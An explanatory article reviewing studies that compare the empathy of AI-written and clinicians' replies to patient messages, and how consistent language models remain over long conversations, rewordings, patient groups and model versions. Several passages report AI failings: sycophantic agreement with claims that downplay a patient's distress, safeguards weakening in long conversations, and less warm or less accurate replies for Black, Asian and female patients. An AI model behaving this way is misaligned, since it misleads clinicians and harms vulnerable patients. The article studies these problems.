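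Most of these studies measured trust and health at the same time, so poor health may have damaged patients' trust. Only four measured trust first, and their average correlation of 0.23 could be due to chance. Birkhäuer and colleagues also found weaker links in better studies. The contrast between subjective and objective results could arise because trust works through expectation, or because contented people give favourable answers to every questionnaire. Neither explanation supports the idea that the diabetic patients in Hojat's study had better blood sugar because they trusted their doctors.

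Trust might still improve health slowly by changing what patients do. The usual figure for adherence comes from a 2009 meta-analysis by Kelly Haskard Zolnierek and Robin DiMatteo, which drew mainly on correlational studies. *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* reports that poor communication is associated with a 19% higher risk that patients will not follow a physician's recommendations. This increase is relative, so if 40 in 100 patients of good communicators did not follow the advice, about 48 in 100 patients of poor communicators would not. That difference would be meaningful in a large clinic, but some of it may arise because patients who already intend to follow advice have easier conversations with their doctors.

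A clinician's manner may also affect whether patients sue. Wendy Levinson and colleagues (1997) recorded routine visits to American doctors, some of whom had faced malpractice claims. Primary care doctors without claims told patients more about what to expect from the visit, used more humour, checked more often that patients had understood, and spent about three minutes longer with them. The researchers found no such differences among surgeons. They recorded the visits after the claims, so being sued may have made some doctors more guarded, rather than their guardedness leading to the claims.

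### Would the benefits carry over to software?

Nearly all this evidence comes from spoken conversation. Bishop and colleagues excluded patients who consulted only in writing. *Unlikely Storyteller* notes that a text has to convey empathy almost entirely through its wording and the order of its statements.

Telephone consultations offer some indirect evidence. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, patients who gave their doctor a high CARE score had about six times the odds of feeling better able to cope as patients who gave a low score. The odds ratio was nearly the same by telephone (6.4) as face to face (6.2), so the association does not depend on seeing the doctor's face. But telephone patients could still hear the doctor's voice and knew that someone was listening. Patients also rated the doctor and themselves in the same survey, so the doubts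 about the back-pain study apply here too.

Disclosure is probably the hardest benefit to reproduce in writing. Thirioux and colleagues cite research showing that patients hint at private matters through posture and gesture before mentioning them, and then reveal more if the physician responds with a gesture rather than words. A model answering a portal message cannot see the patient or nod to her. But each of its replies can end with a question about what worries her most, which a physician with ninety seconds per message may not include. Patients who fear being judged may also find it easier to answer a machine. More disclosure improves a diagnosis only if someone acts on it, though. If the woman with the mammogram tells a chatbot that she has felt a lump, the clinic has to make sure a clinician sees that message quickly.

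Adherence depends partly on whether patients understand what to do. Software can explain why a tablet works better with food and repeat the explanation patiently the next day. It is less likely to give patients the sense that a doctor is worried about them, which Halpern and her coauthors consider important to adherence. A physician who edits and signs a draft may keep her patients' existing trust, while trust in a chatbot has to be built from the start. Much may also depend on whether patients know what they are talking to. Since trust and health behaviour are only weakly correlated even with human clinicians, lower trust might have only a modest effect on what patients do.

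The effects of expectation depend more on what a message contains. *The effect of patient-practitioner communication on pain* (2016) concludes that positive suggestions and information that prepares patients for what will happen both seem to reduce pain, although it remains unclear which elements are responsible. A model can tell someone what a biopsy will feel like about as well as a nurse can. But a prediction that a treatment will help has to be believed, and a physiotherapist who has just examined the knee has better grounds for optimism than a system that has read a short description of it. In the osteoarthritis interviews, clinicians' optimistic messages were believable partly because they were realistic.

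Anxiety about a test result may be the most promising case. If the woman is calmer because she learned that most recalled patients do not have cancer, the sentence should help whether a clinician or a model wrote it. If she is calmer because someone at the clinic seems to have thought about her, a model's sentence may not have the same effect. The trials of human clinicians do little to show which explanation is right, because they combined information with warmth.

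Most of the direct evidence about software comes from ratings of the text it helps write. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pools four studies in which replies written with AI scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy than physicians' own replies. The same review found mixed results for patient satisfaction and no study that directly assessed long-term trust.

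Even a gain of that size might do little for health. In the back-pain study, each additional point on the CARE measure was associated with 0.014 points less pain, and the standard deviation of CARE scores was 11.6 points. If a model could raise every patient's rating by one standard deviation, and the whole association were causal, average pain would fall by about 0.16 points out of 10, which a patient would be unlikely to notice.

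## Are AI replies more empathic than clinicians' replies?

That calculation assumed that a model could raise patients' ratings of empathy by a full standard deviation. The figure comes from experiments in which people read replies to medical questions, usually without knowing whether a clinician or an AI system had written them. In most of these experiments, readers found the AI's replies more empathic. But the size of the advantage varies widely and seems to depend heavily on which clinicians the AI was compared with.

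### The Reddit study

This literature began with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). Inzlicht and Cameron suspected that the physicians in this comparison were overworked. Ayers and colleagues randomly selected 195 questions that a physician had answered in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question. Health professionals answer as volunteers, and moderators check their credentials. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers pasted each question into a new session and saved the reply from GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then used.

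Three health professionals from a team of five then compared each pair of replies. The replies appeared in random order, and the researchers had removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". The raters chose the better reply and scored both for quality and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided", from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic). They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

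| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average empathy score | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Replies scoring at least 4 for empathy | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Replies scoring below 3 for empathy | 14.9% | 80.5% |
| Average quality score | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

People often quote the 45.1% and 4.6%, a nearly tenfold difference. The ratio is so large partly because hardly any physicians' replies scored 4 or higher. The average gap of 1.5 points is less dramatic but still large on a scale from 1 to 5.

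One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. In three sentences, the physician said the person would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed the signs that call for urgent help, and said blindness was unlikely. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the physician's scored 2.33. Another person had hit their head on a metal bar, and the physician replied with only a list of danger signs. The three raters scored that list slightly higher than ChatGPT's answer for quality but half as high for empathy, and all of them still preferred ChatGPT's answer.

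Quality and empathy scores correlated at 0.59 for physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's, so empathy was a better sign of quality in physicians' replies than in ChatGPT's.

The raters were among the paper's authors. They did not know who had written each reply, but ChatGPT's long, orderly paragraphs may have been easy to recognise. Ayers and colleagues had not validated their empathy question, and they point out that patients might judge the replies differently.

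### Fifteen comparisons

Howick's essay about AI beating doctors responded to a review he co-wrote, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025). The review covered studies up to November 2024 that compared language models with health workers on questions from real patients. In 13 of the 15 studies, raters judged at least one AI system significantly more empathic than the health workers.

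The review could pool 13 studies, all of which tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The average standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

AI replies scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores for AI and human replies follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time. This is because the gap between two random replies varies more than either score does, by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Dividing 0.87 by 1.41 gives 0.62, and about 73% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.62 standard deviations above its middle. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 65% and 80%.

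Results varied widely around the average, from an SMD of 2.08 in the study most favourable to AI to −0.99 in the least favourable, where the human replies scored higher. Howcroft and colleagues calculated an I² of 97%, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. For GPT-4 alone, the average SMD was 1.03. Based on a standard calculation from the review's figures, a hospital running its own comparison with GPT-4 could expect an SMD anywhere from about −0.1 to 2.1.

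Only one of the 15 studies used a validated scale. In that study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis in Italy used the CARE measure to rate ChatGPT's and neurologists' replies to common questions about the disease. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher (SMD 0.15), the smallest advantage for AI in the pool. This implies that a randomly chosen ChatGPT score would exceed a randomly chosen neurologist score about 54% of the time. The study used GPT-3.5 and only four patient emails, so the scale may not be the reason for the small gap. Still, the result gives some reason to suspect that a single question about empathy exaggerates AI's lead.

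None of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions themselves. Some had the same disease as the person asking, but others were clinicians, students or members of the public. Howcroft and colleagues infer that written AI replies are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy, but ratings by proxies are not enough to support that inference.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the review behind the figure of one standard deviation, reports an SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) from four studies. It adds little independent support for the result because Howcroft and colleagues had probably already pooled all four. One passage of the review includes the Reddit study among the four, while another has a study of inflammatory bowel disease in its place. By Howcroft and colleagues' estimates, the set with the Reddit study averages about 1.1,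 and the set with the bowel study, which found almost no difference, would average about 0.6. The review's figure is much closer to the first average, so it probably comes from the set with the Reddit study, all of which Howcroft and colleagues included.

### How much of the gap is length

ChatGPT's replies to the Reddit questions were four times as long as the physicians', and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. They therefore analyzed the longer physician replies separately. Raters still preferred ChatGPT in 71% of evaluations when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62% when it was in the longest quarter. But the longest quarter of physician replies included some as short as 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168, so the check did not compare replies of equal length.

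In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) tried to equalise length in advance. They gave three models 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told them to keep each reply to 125 words, the physicians' average. Six doctors who specialise in cancer or palliative care rated the replies without knowing their source.

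| Author of the reply | Average words | Empathy, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

GPT-4 kept roughly to the length limit and still scored 0.85 points higher than the physicians, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Claude's further lead over GPT-4 may be partly due to its 58 extra words.

Although the average lengths were equal, the confidence intervals in the paper imply that the physicians' replies varied in length more than ten times as much as GPT-4's. A few very long replies could have raised the physicians' average to 125 words while most fell well short of it, so GPT-4 may still have written more than the typical physician. Howcroft and colleagues include a small study that compared two versions of ChatGPT's answers to questions about breast reconstruction with a plastic surgery team's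 answers. The full version scored significantly higher for empathy than the team's answers, but the brief version did not.

Yong and Chua (2024) measured how the length of replies to complaints affected their ratings. They gave GPT-4 patients' emails to a hospital and asked 188 people, most of them health workers, to rate its replies alongside those of the hospital's patient relations staff. GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's 76, with median empathy scores of 8 and 4 out of 10. Each extra word was associated with a score 0.015 to 0.019 points higher. At that rate, GPT-4's 162 extra words would account for 2.4 to 3.1 points of the 4-point difference. But this may overstate the effect of length, because GPT-4's longer replies may have been better liked for other reasons. When Yong and Chua analysed the two sources separately, length predicted scores only for the staff's replies.

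EMARKETER's *Patients prefer AI-generated electronic health record messages* describes a Stanford study with a similar result, in which 30 people rated messages by clinicians and by a language model. They were less satisfied with clinicians' messages when these were short, but length made no such difference for the model's messages. Extra length may help only until a reply has acknowledged the patient's worry and answered the question, and perhaps models nearly always write enough to do both.

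Length can distort the comparison, but it also gives a reply room to be warm. Cutting the warmer of the two mammogram replies to the length of the other would remove most of what makes it warm. Still, the length studies suggest that some of AI's lead comes from the time it takes a person to type.

### Volunteers and patients' own doctors

Physicians on r/AskDocs answer strangers without pay, without seeing their records, and will probably never hear from them again. Chen and colleagues suspect that physicians' effort and commitment vary more on an anonymous forum than in a real relationship with a patient. Quartz, in a July 2026 critique, goes further, stating that the doctors wrote little because they had other patients to see that day. This is plausible, but the Reddit study did not record what else the doctors were doing that day.

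Burns and colleagues compared ChatGPT and Gemini with physicians on a website where users pay for answers. These paid physicians averaged 194 words per reply, nearly four times as many as the Reddit volunteers. Two coders labelled the emotion in each sentence. The dominant tone was neutral in almost every physician and chatbot reply, since most of a medical answer is information. But 13 of the 100 physicians' replies contained only neutral sentences, compared with one of Gemini's and none of ChatGPT's. Less welcome was that fear was the second most common emotion more often in Gemini's replies than in the physicians'.

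The studies that Howcroft and colleagues pooled show a similar pattern when one sorts them by where the questions came from.

| Source of the questions | SMD in each study | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums | 0.80, 0.97, 1.44, 1.44, 1.91 | 1.44 |
| Patients' messages in private records | −0.99, 0.15, 0.23, 0.48, 0.83, 1.42, 2.08 | 0.48 |
| A hospital reception desk | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The 2.08 comes from the complaints study, where the people who wrote the human replies were not treating the patients. Sorting a dozen studies into groups after the fact gives only weak evidence, because the groups also differ in specialty, raters and model. Still, a middle value of 0.48 is probably a better guide for a clinic than the 1.91 from Reddit.

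In only two of the 15 studies did health workers reply to their own patients with access to the patients' records, and those two had opposite results. The 0.48 comes from a study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, where 16 primary care physicians rated 344 pairs of AI and human replies to patient portal messages. Healthcare IT News' *GenAI-enabled EHRs match human clinicians in messaging, new study shows* reports a 9.5% lead for AI on understandability and tone. On Reddit, ChatGPT's average empathy score was 70% higher than the physicians'.

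The −0.99 comes from dermatology. Physicians rated the dermatologists' replies significantly more empathic than GPT-3.5's. Lay raters also preferred the dermatologists, but that difference could be due to chance. The other study in which AI did worse also involved dermatologists, but its design was very different. Coders counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chats by clinicians and by Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. The clinicians used more of these expressions overall, although the model expressed compassion more often. The developers had not instructed the model to sound empathic, and the study does not report hiding the source from the coders. Two studies this different are not enough to show that dermatologists are unusually empathic or that AI is unusually lacking in empathy in dermatology.

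The bowel-disease study suggests that AI's lead in empathy disappears when doctors write warmly. ChatGPT averaged 3.98 for empathy on a five-point scale, and the gastroenterologists averaged 3.95. On Reddit, ChatGPT's average was not much lower, at 3.65, but the physicians averaged 2.15, little more than half the gastroenterologists' score. The raters and questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

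The AI's advantage also disappeared in a 2026 study of written explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. Thirty health professionals rated the texts for empathy, and an estimated 43% of physicians' texts and 42% of the AI's scored at least 4. When physicians revised the AI's drafts, the share was 85%. The study used invented scenarios at one hospital, but it suggests that AI drafts revised by physicians can seem more empathic than texts written by either alone.

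Canio Martinelli, lead author of the 2026 *JAMA* essay "Artificial Intelligence Is Not the End of the Physician", interprets AI's high scores much as Howick does. According to ITEdgeNews, Martinelli sees them as a warning about what has happened inside health systems, not as evidence of compassion in machines. The Reddit study gives little support to this interpretation because the volunteers were not writing under hospital rules or quotas. The portal studies, where AI's advantage is smaller, are more relevant.

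### When patients do the rating

A large share of the raters in these studies are clinicians, whose opinion of a reply may not match a patient's. In a follow-up to the cancer study, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people with cancer to rate replies, and they too found the chatbots' more empathic than the physicians'. But patients and physicians perceived empathy differently, so doctors who check the tone of a model's replies for a hospital may be checking for the wrong things. The patients were also judging answers to someone else's question.

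Empathy ratings can vary with the language and the rater, as a lupus study in Howcroft and colleagues' review shows. It compared GPT-4 with rheumatologists, using both rheumatologists and patients as raters. In Chinese, the rheumatologists rated GPT-4 significantly higher, but the patients did not. In English, the patients rated GPT-4 significantly higher, but the rheumatologists did not. A study that made only one of these four comparisons could have reported either a clear advantage for AI or no difference.

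CAPC's *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer* summarises a study in which people with cancer preferred empathic statements by AI to those by palliative care physicians. The study identified positive language as a possible reason. If that is right, patients may partly be rewarding optimism rather than understanding. A reply can offer both, as when the woman with the mammogram learns that most women in her position do not have cancer. But when the news is bad, a palliative care physician may choose a sombre sentence because it is true, and patients may rate it lower as a result.

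### From one reply to a conversation

Nearly all these comparisons judged a single reply. As Quartz points out, ChatGPT did not have to follow up, build trust over weeks or tell a patient something unwelcome. It also was not tested on whether it noticed what the patient had left out.

The bowel-disease study included some excerpts from consultations in which the patient and doctor exchanged several messages. Raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the physicians in these excerpts, although they rated the two equally empathic overall. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may miss emotional cues that build up over these exchanges.

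Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, examined whole conversations. They drew on 1,800 transcripts in which volunteers acted out a medical scenario and asked a model what to do. They picked 12 of the longest conversations from two of the scenarios, four each with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Two experts scored them with an adapted instrument for judging how medical school applicants talk to patients. They marked four skills as plus, minus or neutral, including sensitivity (responding to feelings) and structuring (asking the right questions and organising the conversation).

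The models were almost always polite, which fits the earlier studies. Their sensitivity was mixed. GPT-4o earned one plus in four conversations, while Llama 3 earned two pluses and two minuses. Structuring was the weakest skill, and neither of those models earned a plus for it. Models tended to express sympathy at the first mention of a symptom but not when they later brought up an alarming diagnosis, where it would have mattered more. One volunteer, playing a patient who had been in severe pain for months, asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day. Both times the model replied that it could find no information about this.

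An experiment that scored only the opening reply would have missed most of these failures. But Amelung and colleagues chose unusually long conversations, which may have become long because the model was not helping. They had no clinicians for comparison, so their results do not show that doctors would have done better in the same text chat. The models were also well behind the newest ones when the paper appeared in August 2026.

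Simulated consultations with AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations, point in the opposite direction. Medical Economics mentions comparative studies in which AMIE outperformed physicians in simulated examinations. These examinations test more than a single reply does, because the system has to ask questions and react to the answers. But the patient is normally an actor, who is not frightened and has learned in advance what to worry about. Google has since tried a chatbot on 98 real patients (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026), but without a comparison group.

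AMIE is a specialised system for taking medical histories, whereas the models in Amelung and colleagues' transcripts were general-purpose and waited for the user to lead. This difference may explain some of the gap in results. A clinic should therefore be cautious about assuming that a chatbot that writes warm replies can also conduct a good conversation.

### Newer models and speech

The pooled results are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Two studies from 2026 tested models released in 2025, and neither found a clear-cut advantage for AI.

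*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' answers with those of several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 50 questions from official American health websites and 50 that patients had asked physicians online. Software that classifies tone labelled 43% to 45% of the models' ordinary replies "very negative", compared with 37% of the experts'. This is a crude measure of empathy, since a reply that lists more complications could be rated more negative without being colder. Replies from GPT-5 and Claude could also be harder to read, at up to about a seventeenth-grade level, compared with roughly twelfth grade for the experts'. Telling GPT-5 to write empathically lowered its reading level by as much as seven grades.

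Barone and colleagues also had the models rewrite the experts' answers, and patients consistently preferred these versions for their clarity and emotional tone. No model surpassed the physicians on knowledge-related criteria, although this finding relies on a simulated expert assessment. As in the intensive care study, where a physician revised the model's draft, the best text came from a person and a model together. Here the model revised the expert's draft, so the facts still come from the person responsible for them.

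Researchers at Dartmouth compared replies from six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with clinicians' actual replies to anonymised patient messages. NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports that the models expressed empathy but often failed to ask the follow-up questions that physicians ask. They also introduced enough errors that some of the physicians involved did not want to use them. A question such as "has the pain moved?" may add little to a rating of warmth, but it helps a clinician understand the patient's situation, and most medical definitions of empathy require that understanding.

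Speech is a larger gap in the evidence. Howcroft and colleagues found no study that compared a voice-enabled chatbot with health workers. At the hospital reception desk, software transcribed patients' speech and read the model's answers aloud, but raters scored empathy from the transcripts alone. Nurses also supervised that system, so its score doesn't measure the model alone. About a quarter of general practice appointments in Britain are by telephone, where a doctor can pause, lower their voice or let a patient cry. Studies of written replies cannot show how a synthetic voice would compare with a doctor's.

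### No comparison covers a working day

None of these comparisons tracked clinicians or models over a working day. All ten studies in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* examined single exchanges or written scenarios, without repeated contact or follow-up. Ayers and colleagues and Burns and colleagues started a fresh session for every question, so the models never replied late in a long session. Neither team analysed when the physicians wrote their replies or how many they had already answered, so the physicians' scores could come from rested doctors, exhausted ones or a mixture.

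Chen and colleagues found that physicians' scores varied more than chatbots' scores, but this doesn't show that fatigue caused the variation. The forum replies came from many different people, so the scores would vary just as widely if some doctors always wrote warmly and others never did.

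## Does a language model stay consistent?

A language model does not tire over a day's work because its weights are fixed, but its replies can still vary for at least five other reasons. A hospital would have to test for each one separately.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The patient's message | Only the random element in the choice of words |
| Length | The patient and the problem | How much conversation has gone before |
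| Wording | The medical problem | How the patient describes it |
| Patient group | The medical problem | Who the patient appears to be |
| Version | Everything the patient writes | The model behind the service |

### The same message twice

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. To measure how much difference chance makes, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models about 100 instructions for each of six kinds of task, such as maths problems, computer code and summaries of documents. They ran each instruction ten times and scored the results from 0 to 100. They defined a model's "unreliability" as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction.

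When the whole instruction came in one message, the gap averaged 14 points for GPT-4.1 and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with nearly 50 for the two weakest models. Lowering the temperature narrowed the gap. The better models therefore performed similarly, though not identically, each time.

These scores don't show how much a model's warmth varies, because two replies can use different words and be equally kind. A hospital could measure this by sending the model the same 20 messages ten times each and asking patients to rate the warmth of all 200 replies. It should look at the lowest ratings as well as the average, since each patient sees only one reply.

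### Ten messages later

A model's earlier replies stay in its context window, so a mistake in its third reply becomes part of the input for its fourth. Laban and colleagues tested this by splitting each instruction into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per message. Patients often write like this. The woman with the mammogram might ask what "incomplete" means, then add that her sister had breast cancer, and finally mention that she missed last year's scan.

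Spreading the information out lowered performance by 39% on average. The 90th-percentile score, which reflects the models' best attempts, fell by only about 16%. But unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points, so a model that could still do a task well often did it badly. The models filled in details they had not yet been given, answered in full too early, and kept building on those answers when new information should have changed them. They also relied too heavily on the first and last messages and too little on those in between, where the sister's cancer would be.

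Length alone does not explain this, because performance dropped even in conversations with only two user messages. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes chance from the choice of words, did not solve it either. Unreliability in these conversations was still about 30 points. Tiny differences early on led to larger ones later.

Newer models do slightly better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, compared with 39% for earlier models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to give the same answer when information was spread over several messages as when the question was complete. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance,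 which suggests that better training could largely fix the problem.

Researchers disagree about how well the test represents real users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. It also reports that software that clarified their aims by rewriting their messages recovered much of the loss. A patient who writes "no, that's not what I asked" might therefore do better than the simulated users. Laban expects real users to do worse, because they also change their minds.

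All these experiments used tasks with a fairly clear right answer, and Laban and colleagues did not test open-ended writing. In *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged a related problem, which is that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

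### When prompted warmth fades

A hospital that wants warm replies will probably ask for them in the system prompt. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) tested how long the effect of such an instruction lasts. They ran two small models, Llama 3 and Phi-3, in three ways: with no instruction about empathy, with a system prompt describing the empathy that users wanted, and with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on empathic conversations. They scored conversations of 2, 6 and 10 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply.

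With the system prompt, both models became less empathic as conversations grew longer, Phi-3 more so than Llama 3. With the adapter, they changed much less. Shayegani and colleagues explain that the prompt takes up a smaller share of the context window with every turn, so it has less influence. The model then writes a slightly less empathic reply, which makes the next one less empathic too. An adapter avoids this problem because it changes the model's calculations instead of adding text to the window.

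In one test, a user who had recently learned that they had cancer asked how checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immunotherapy, work. The conversation had been warm until then. Without instructions, the model gave only technical details. With the system prompt it added some encouragement, and with the adapter it added a lot, telling the user "You're doing an amazing job". The last reply may not be the best, because someone who asks a technical question may want it answered without praise. In the conversations that Shayegani and colleagues analysed, people wanted less empathy when they were learning something than when they were distressed.

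The scoring also favoured the adapters, because the researchers designed the scoring software to reward the same patterns of empathy they had trained the adapters to produce. Their general scoring model agreed only moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.43). Larger models usually follow long instructions better, so their warmth may fade more slowly than that of the two models tested. The experiment still gives hospitals a good reason to check later replies as well as the first.

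### One poor reply

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that asked for ratings from the person having the conversation. The 109 participants, all office workers, held 695 conversations with four systems built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The conversations averaged ten turns, and 30% concerned a personal problem. Participants rated the empathy of individual replies and then of the whole conversation.

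The average rating of the replies was good or very good in 604 of the 672 conversations that the researchers could anonymise, and poor or very poor in 20. But 12.7% of the 2,324 replies that participants rated on all seven aspects of empathy received at least one poor mark. Conversations with a poor reply scored 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the system, the topic and the participant's characteristics. The standardised difference was 1.14, larger than AI's average lead of 0.87 over health workers in the studies that Howcroft and colleagues pooled.

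One participant was worried about making progress on several projects. The system sent seven suggestions for being more productive, and the participant replied that this was rather overwhelming. The system's next message contained an apology and three more suggestions. The participant rated that reply poor and called its empathy superficial.

The size of the effect may be overstated, because the same people rated both the replies and the conversations, and someone who was already irritated may have marked both down. Suh and colleagues also tested models from 2023, and their participants were not patients.

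Even a low failure rate adds up over a conversation. Suppose that 3% of a model's replies go wrong, each independently of the others. A study that scored single replies would find that 97% were right, but the chance that ten replies in a row are all right is 0.97^10, or about 74%. About 26% of ten-turn conversations would therefore contain at least one failure, as would about 46% of twenty-turn conversations.

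Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations. The poor replies that Suh and colleagues counted make up at least 4% of all turns. If they had fallen at random, about a third of the conversations would have contained at least one. A rough calculation from the average lengths of conversations with and without a poor reply suggests that only about a quarter did. Models building on their own mistakes could produce this pattern, but so could difficult topics or strict raters. If failures cluster, fewer people encounter one than if failures were random, but those who do may encounter several.

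### Repetition and rising emotion

A model can also keep the same tone but become less helpful because it repeats itself. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 simulated users who wanted emotional support. The conversations were mainly in Chinese and lasted up to 15 turns, and users could leave early if the support was not helping.

Ye and colleagues published turn-by-turn results for one model, Doubao-Pro. Its score for avoiding repetition fell markedly as conversations went on, and its other scores fell slightly. Over whole conversations, it averaged 4.14 out of 5 for consistency but 2.63 for avoiding repetition. A patient might find it kind when a reply calls her worry understandable, but by the fifth time she may wonder whether anyone is reading her messages.

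This study also used a language model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge. Its scores agreed only moderately with those of human participants (correlations of 0.41 to 0.61), and it gave its own conversations the highest average. The results for Doubao-Pro don't depend on that ranking, but one model's decline is weak evidence of how quickly others start to repeat themselves.

Patients may also become more upset as a conversation goes on. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) programmed simulated users to begin with mild confusion and move through blame and frustration to open challenges. The models generally stayed polite and safe, but some replies were shallow, repetitive or preachy, and failures became more likely as the users' emotions intensified. Because the users always grew more hostile over time, the experiment can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect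 of conversation length. The users also kept defending bad behaviour, which makes the test harsher than most portal messages. Still, a relative who has waited three weeks for a biopsy result may well get angrier with each message.

### The same problem in different words

A model has only a patient's words to go on, and two patients with the same problem may describe it very differently. Laban and colleagues offer some reassurance, finding that models kept about 95% of their performance on average when given complete instructions rewritten as lists of short points. However, three of the smaller models lost between 8% and 14%.

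Models may be less consistent with medical messages. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect medical advice, such as adding typos and extra spaces or making the language more dramatic or hesitant. Four models, including GPT-4, then suggested managing the problem at home 7% to 9% more often. Dramatic and informal language had the largest effect.

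Typing errors can affect a model's output partly because software first splits the text into numbered fragments. An extra space or a missing letter can change those fragments, and therefore the calculation, even if a human reader would hardly notice. Another possible reason is that models learned medicine mostly from tidy text, such as textbooks and exam questions. Gourabathina and colleagues measured advice, not warmth, but clinical empathy includes acting on what a patient needs, so a kind reply that keeps someone with a serious symptom at home is not fully empathetic.

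A model's reading of a patient's feelings can also depend on wording. *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (Oram, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by showing them a conversation with a distressed person, followed by a claim that exaggerated or played down that person's emotion. The claim was worded as a neutral question, a suggestion ("Looks like…") or an assertion ("Clearly…"). The models disagreed less often as the wording became more assertive. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best at rejecting claims that exaggerated the emotion, but all three models struggled with claims that played it down.

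Oram and colleagues acknowledge that some of the milder claims may have been partly true, because a person in despair can also feel uncertain. The models also date from 2024. Even so, the result points to a plausible risk of sycophancy in draft replies, where the model goes along with whoever is giving the instructions. If a physician asks for a draft and adds "she's clearly just anxious," the model might write a soothing message that ignores a new symptom the patient reported.

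### Different patients

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) measured the empathy of GPT-4's replies to posts from online mental health forums and found differences by race. Replies to Black posters scored 2% to 15% lower than replies to posters who were white or whose race was unknown. For Asian posters, the gap was 5% to 17%. Telling the model to take characteristics such as race into account reduced the difference.

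These percentages are now out of date, but their likely cause remains, because models still learn from text in which people respond differently to different groups. A name or a turn of phrase may make a less warm reply slightly more probable. Gourabathina and colleagues found a similar problem with gender. The models they tested made about 7% more errors for women and more often suggested that women stay at home, even after the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

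Writing the same thing to everyone would not make care equal either. Ye and colleagues imagine two people whose work presentations went badly. One is a perfectionist who dwells on small mistakes, and the other is resilient but annoyed at getting no useful feedback. If both are told "Don't be too hard on yourself", the perfectionist may feel that the reply dismisses a real responsibility, while the other may find it encouraging. In their tests, GPT-4o scored 3.70 out of 5 for empathy but only 2.79 for how well its replies suited the user.

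To check fairness, a hospital therefore needs both to compare the text that different groups receive and to collect ratings from patients in each group, including those who write in a second language or make a lot of typing errors.

### A new version

How well a system prompt works depends on the model. In the study by Shayegani and colleagues, a system prompt raised Llama 3's empathy score in distressing situations from 0.27 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same approach raised Phi-3's score only from 0.22 to 0.49. These models come from different companies and are not successive versions of one model, but the results show that a prompt tuned on one model may work less well on another.

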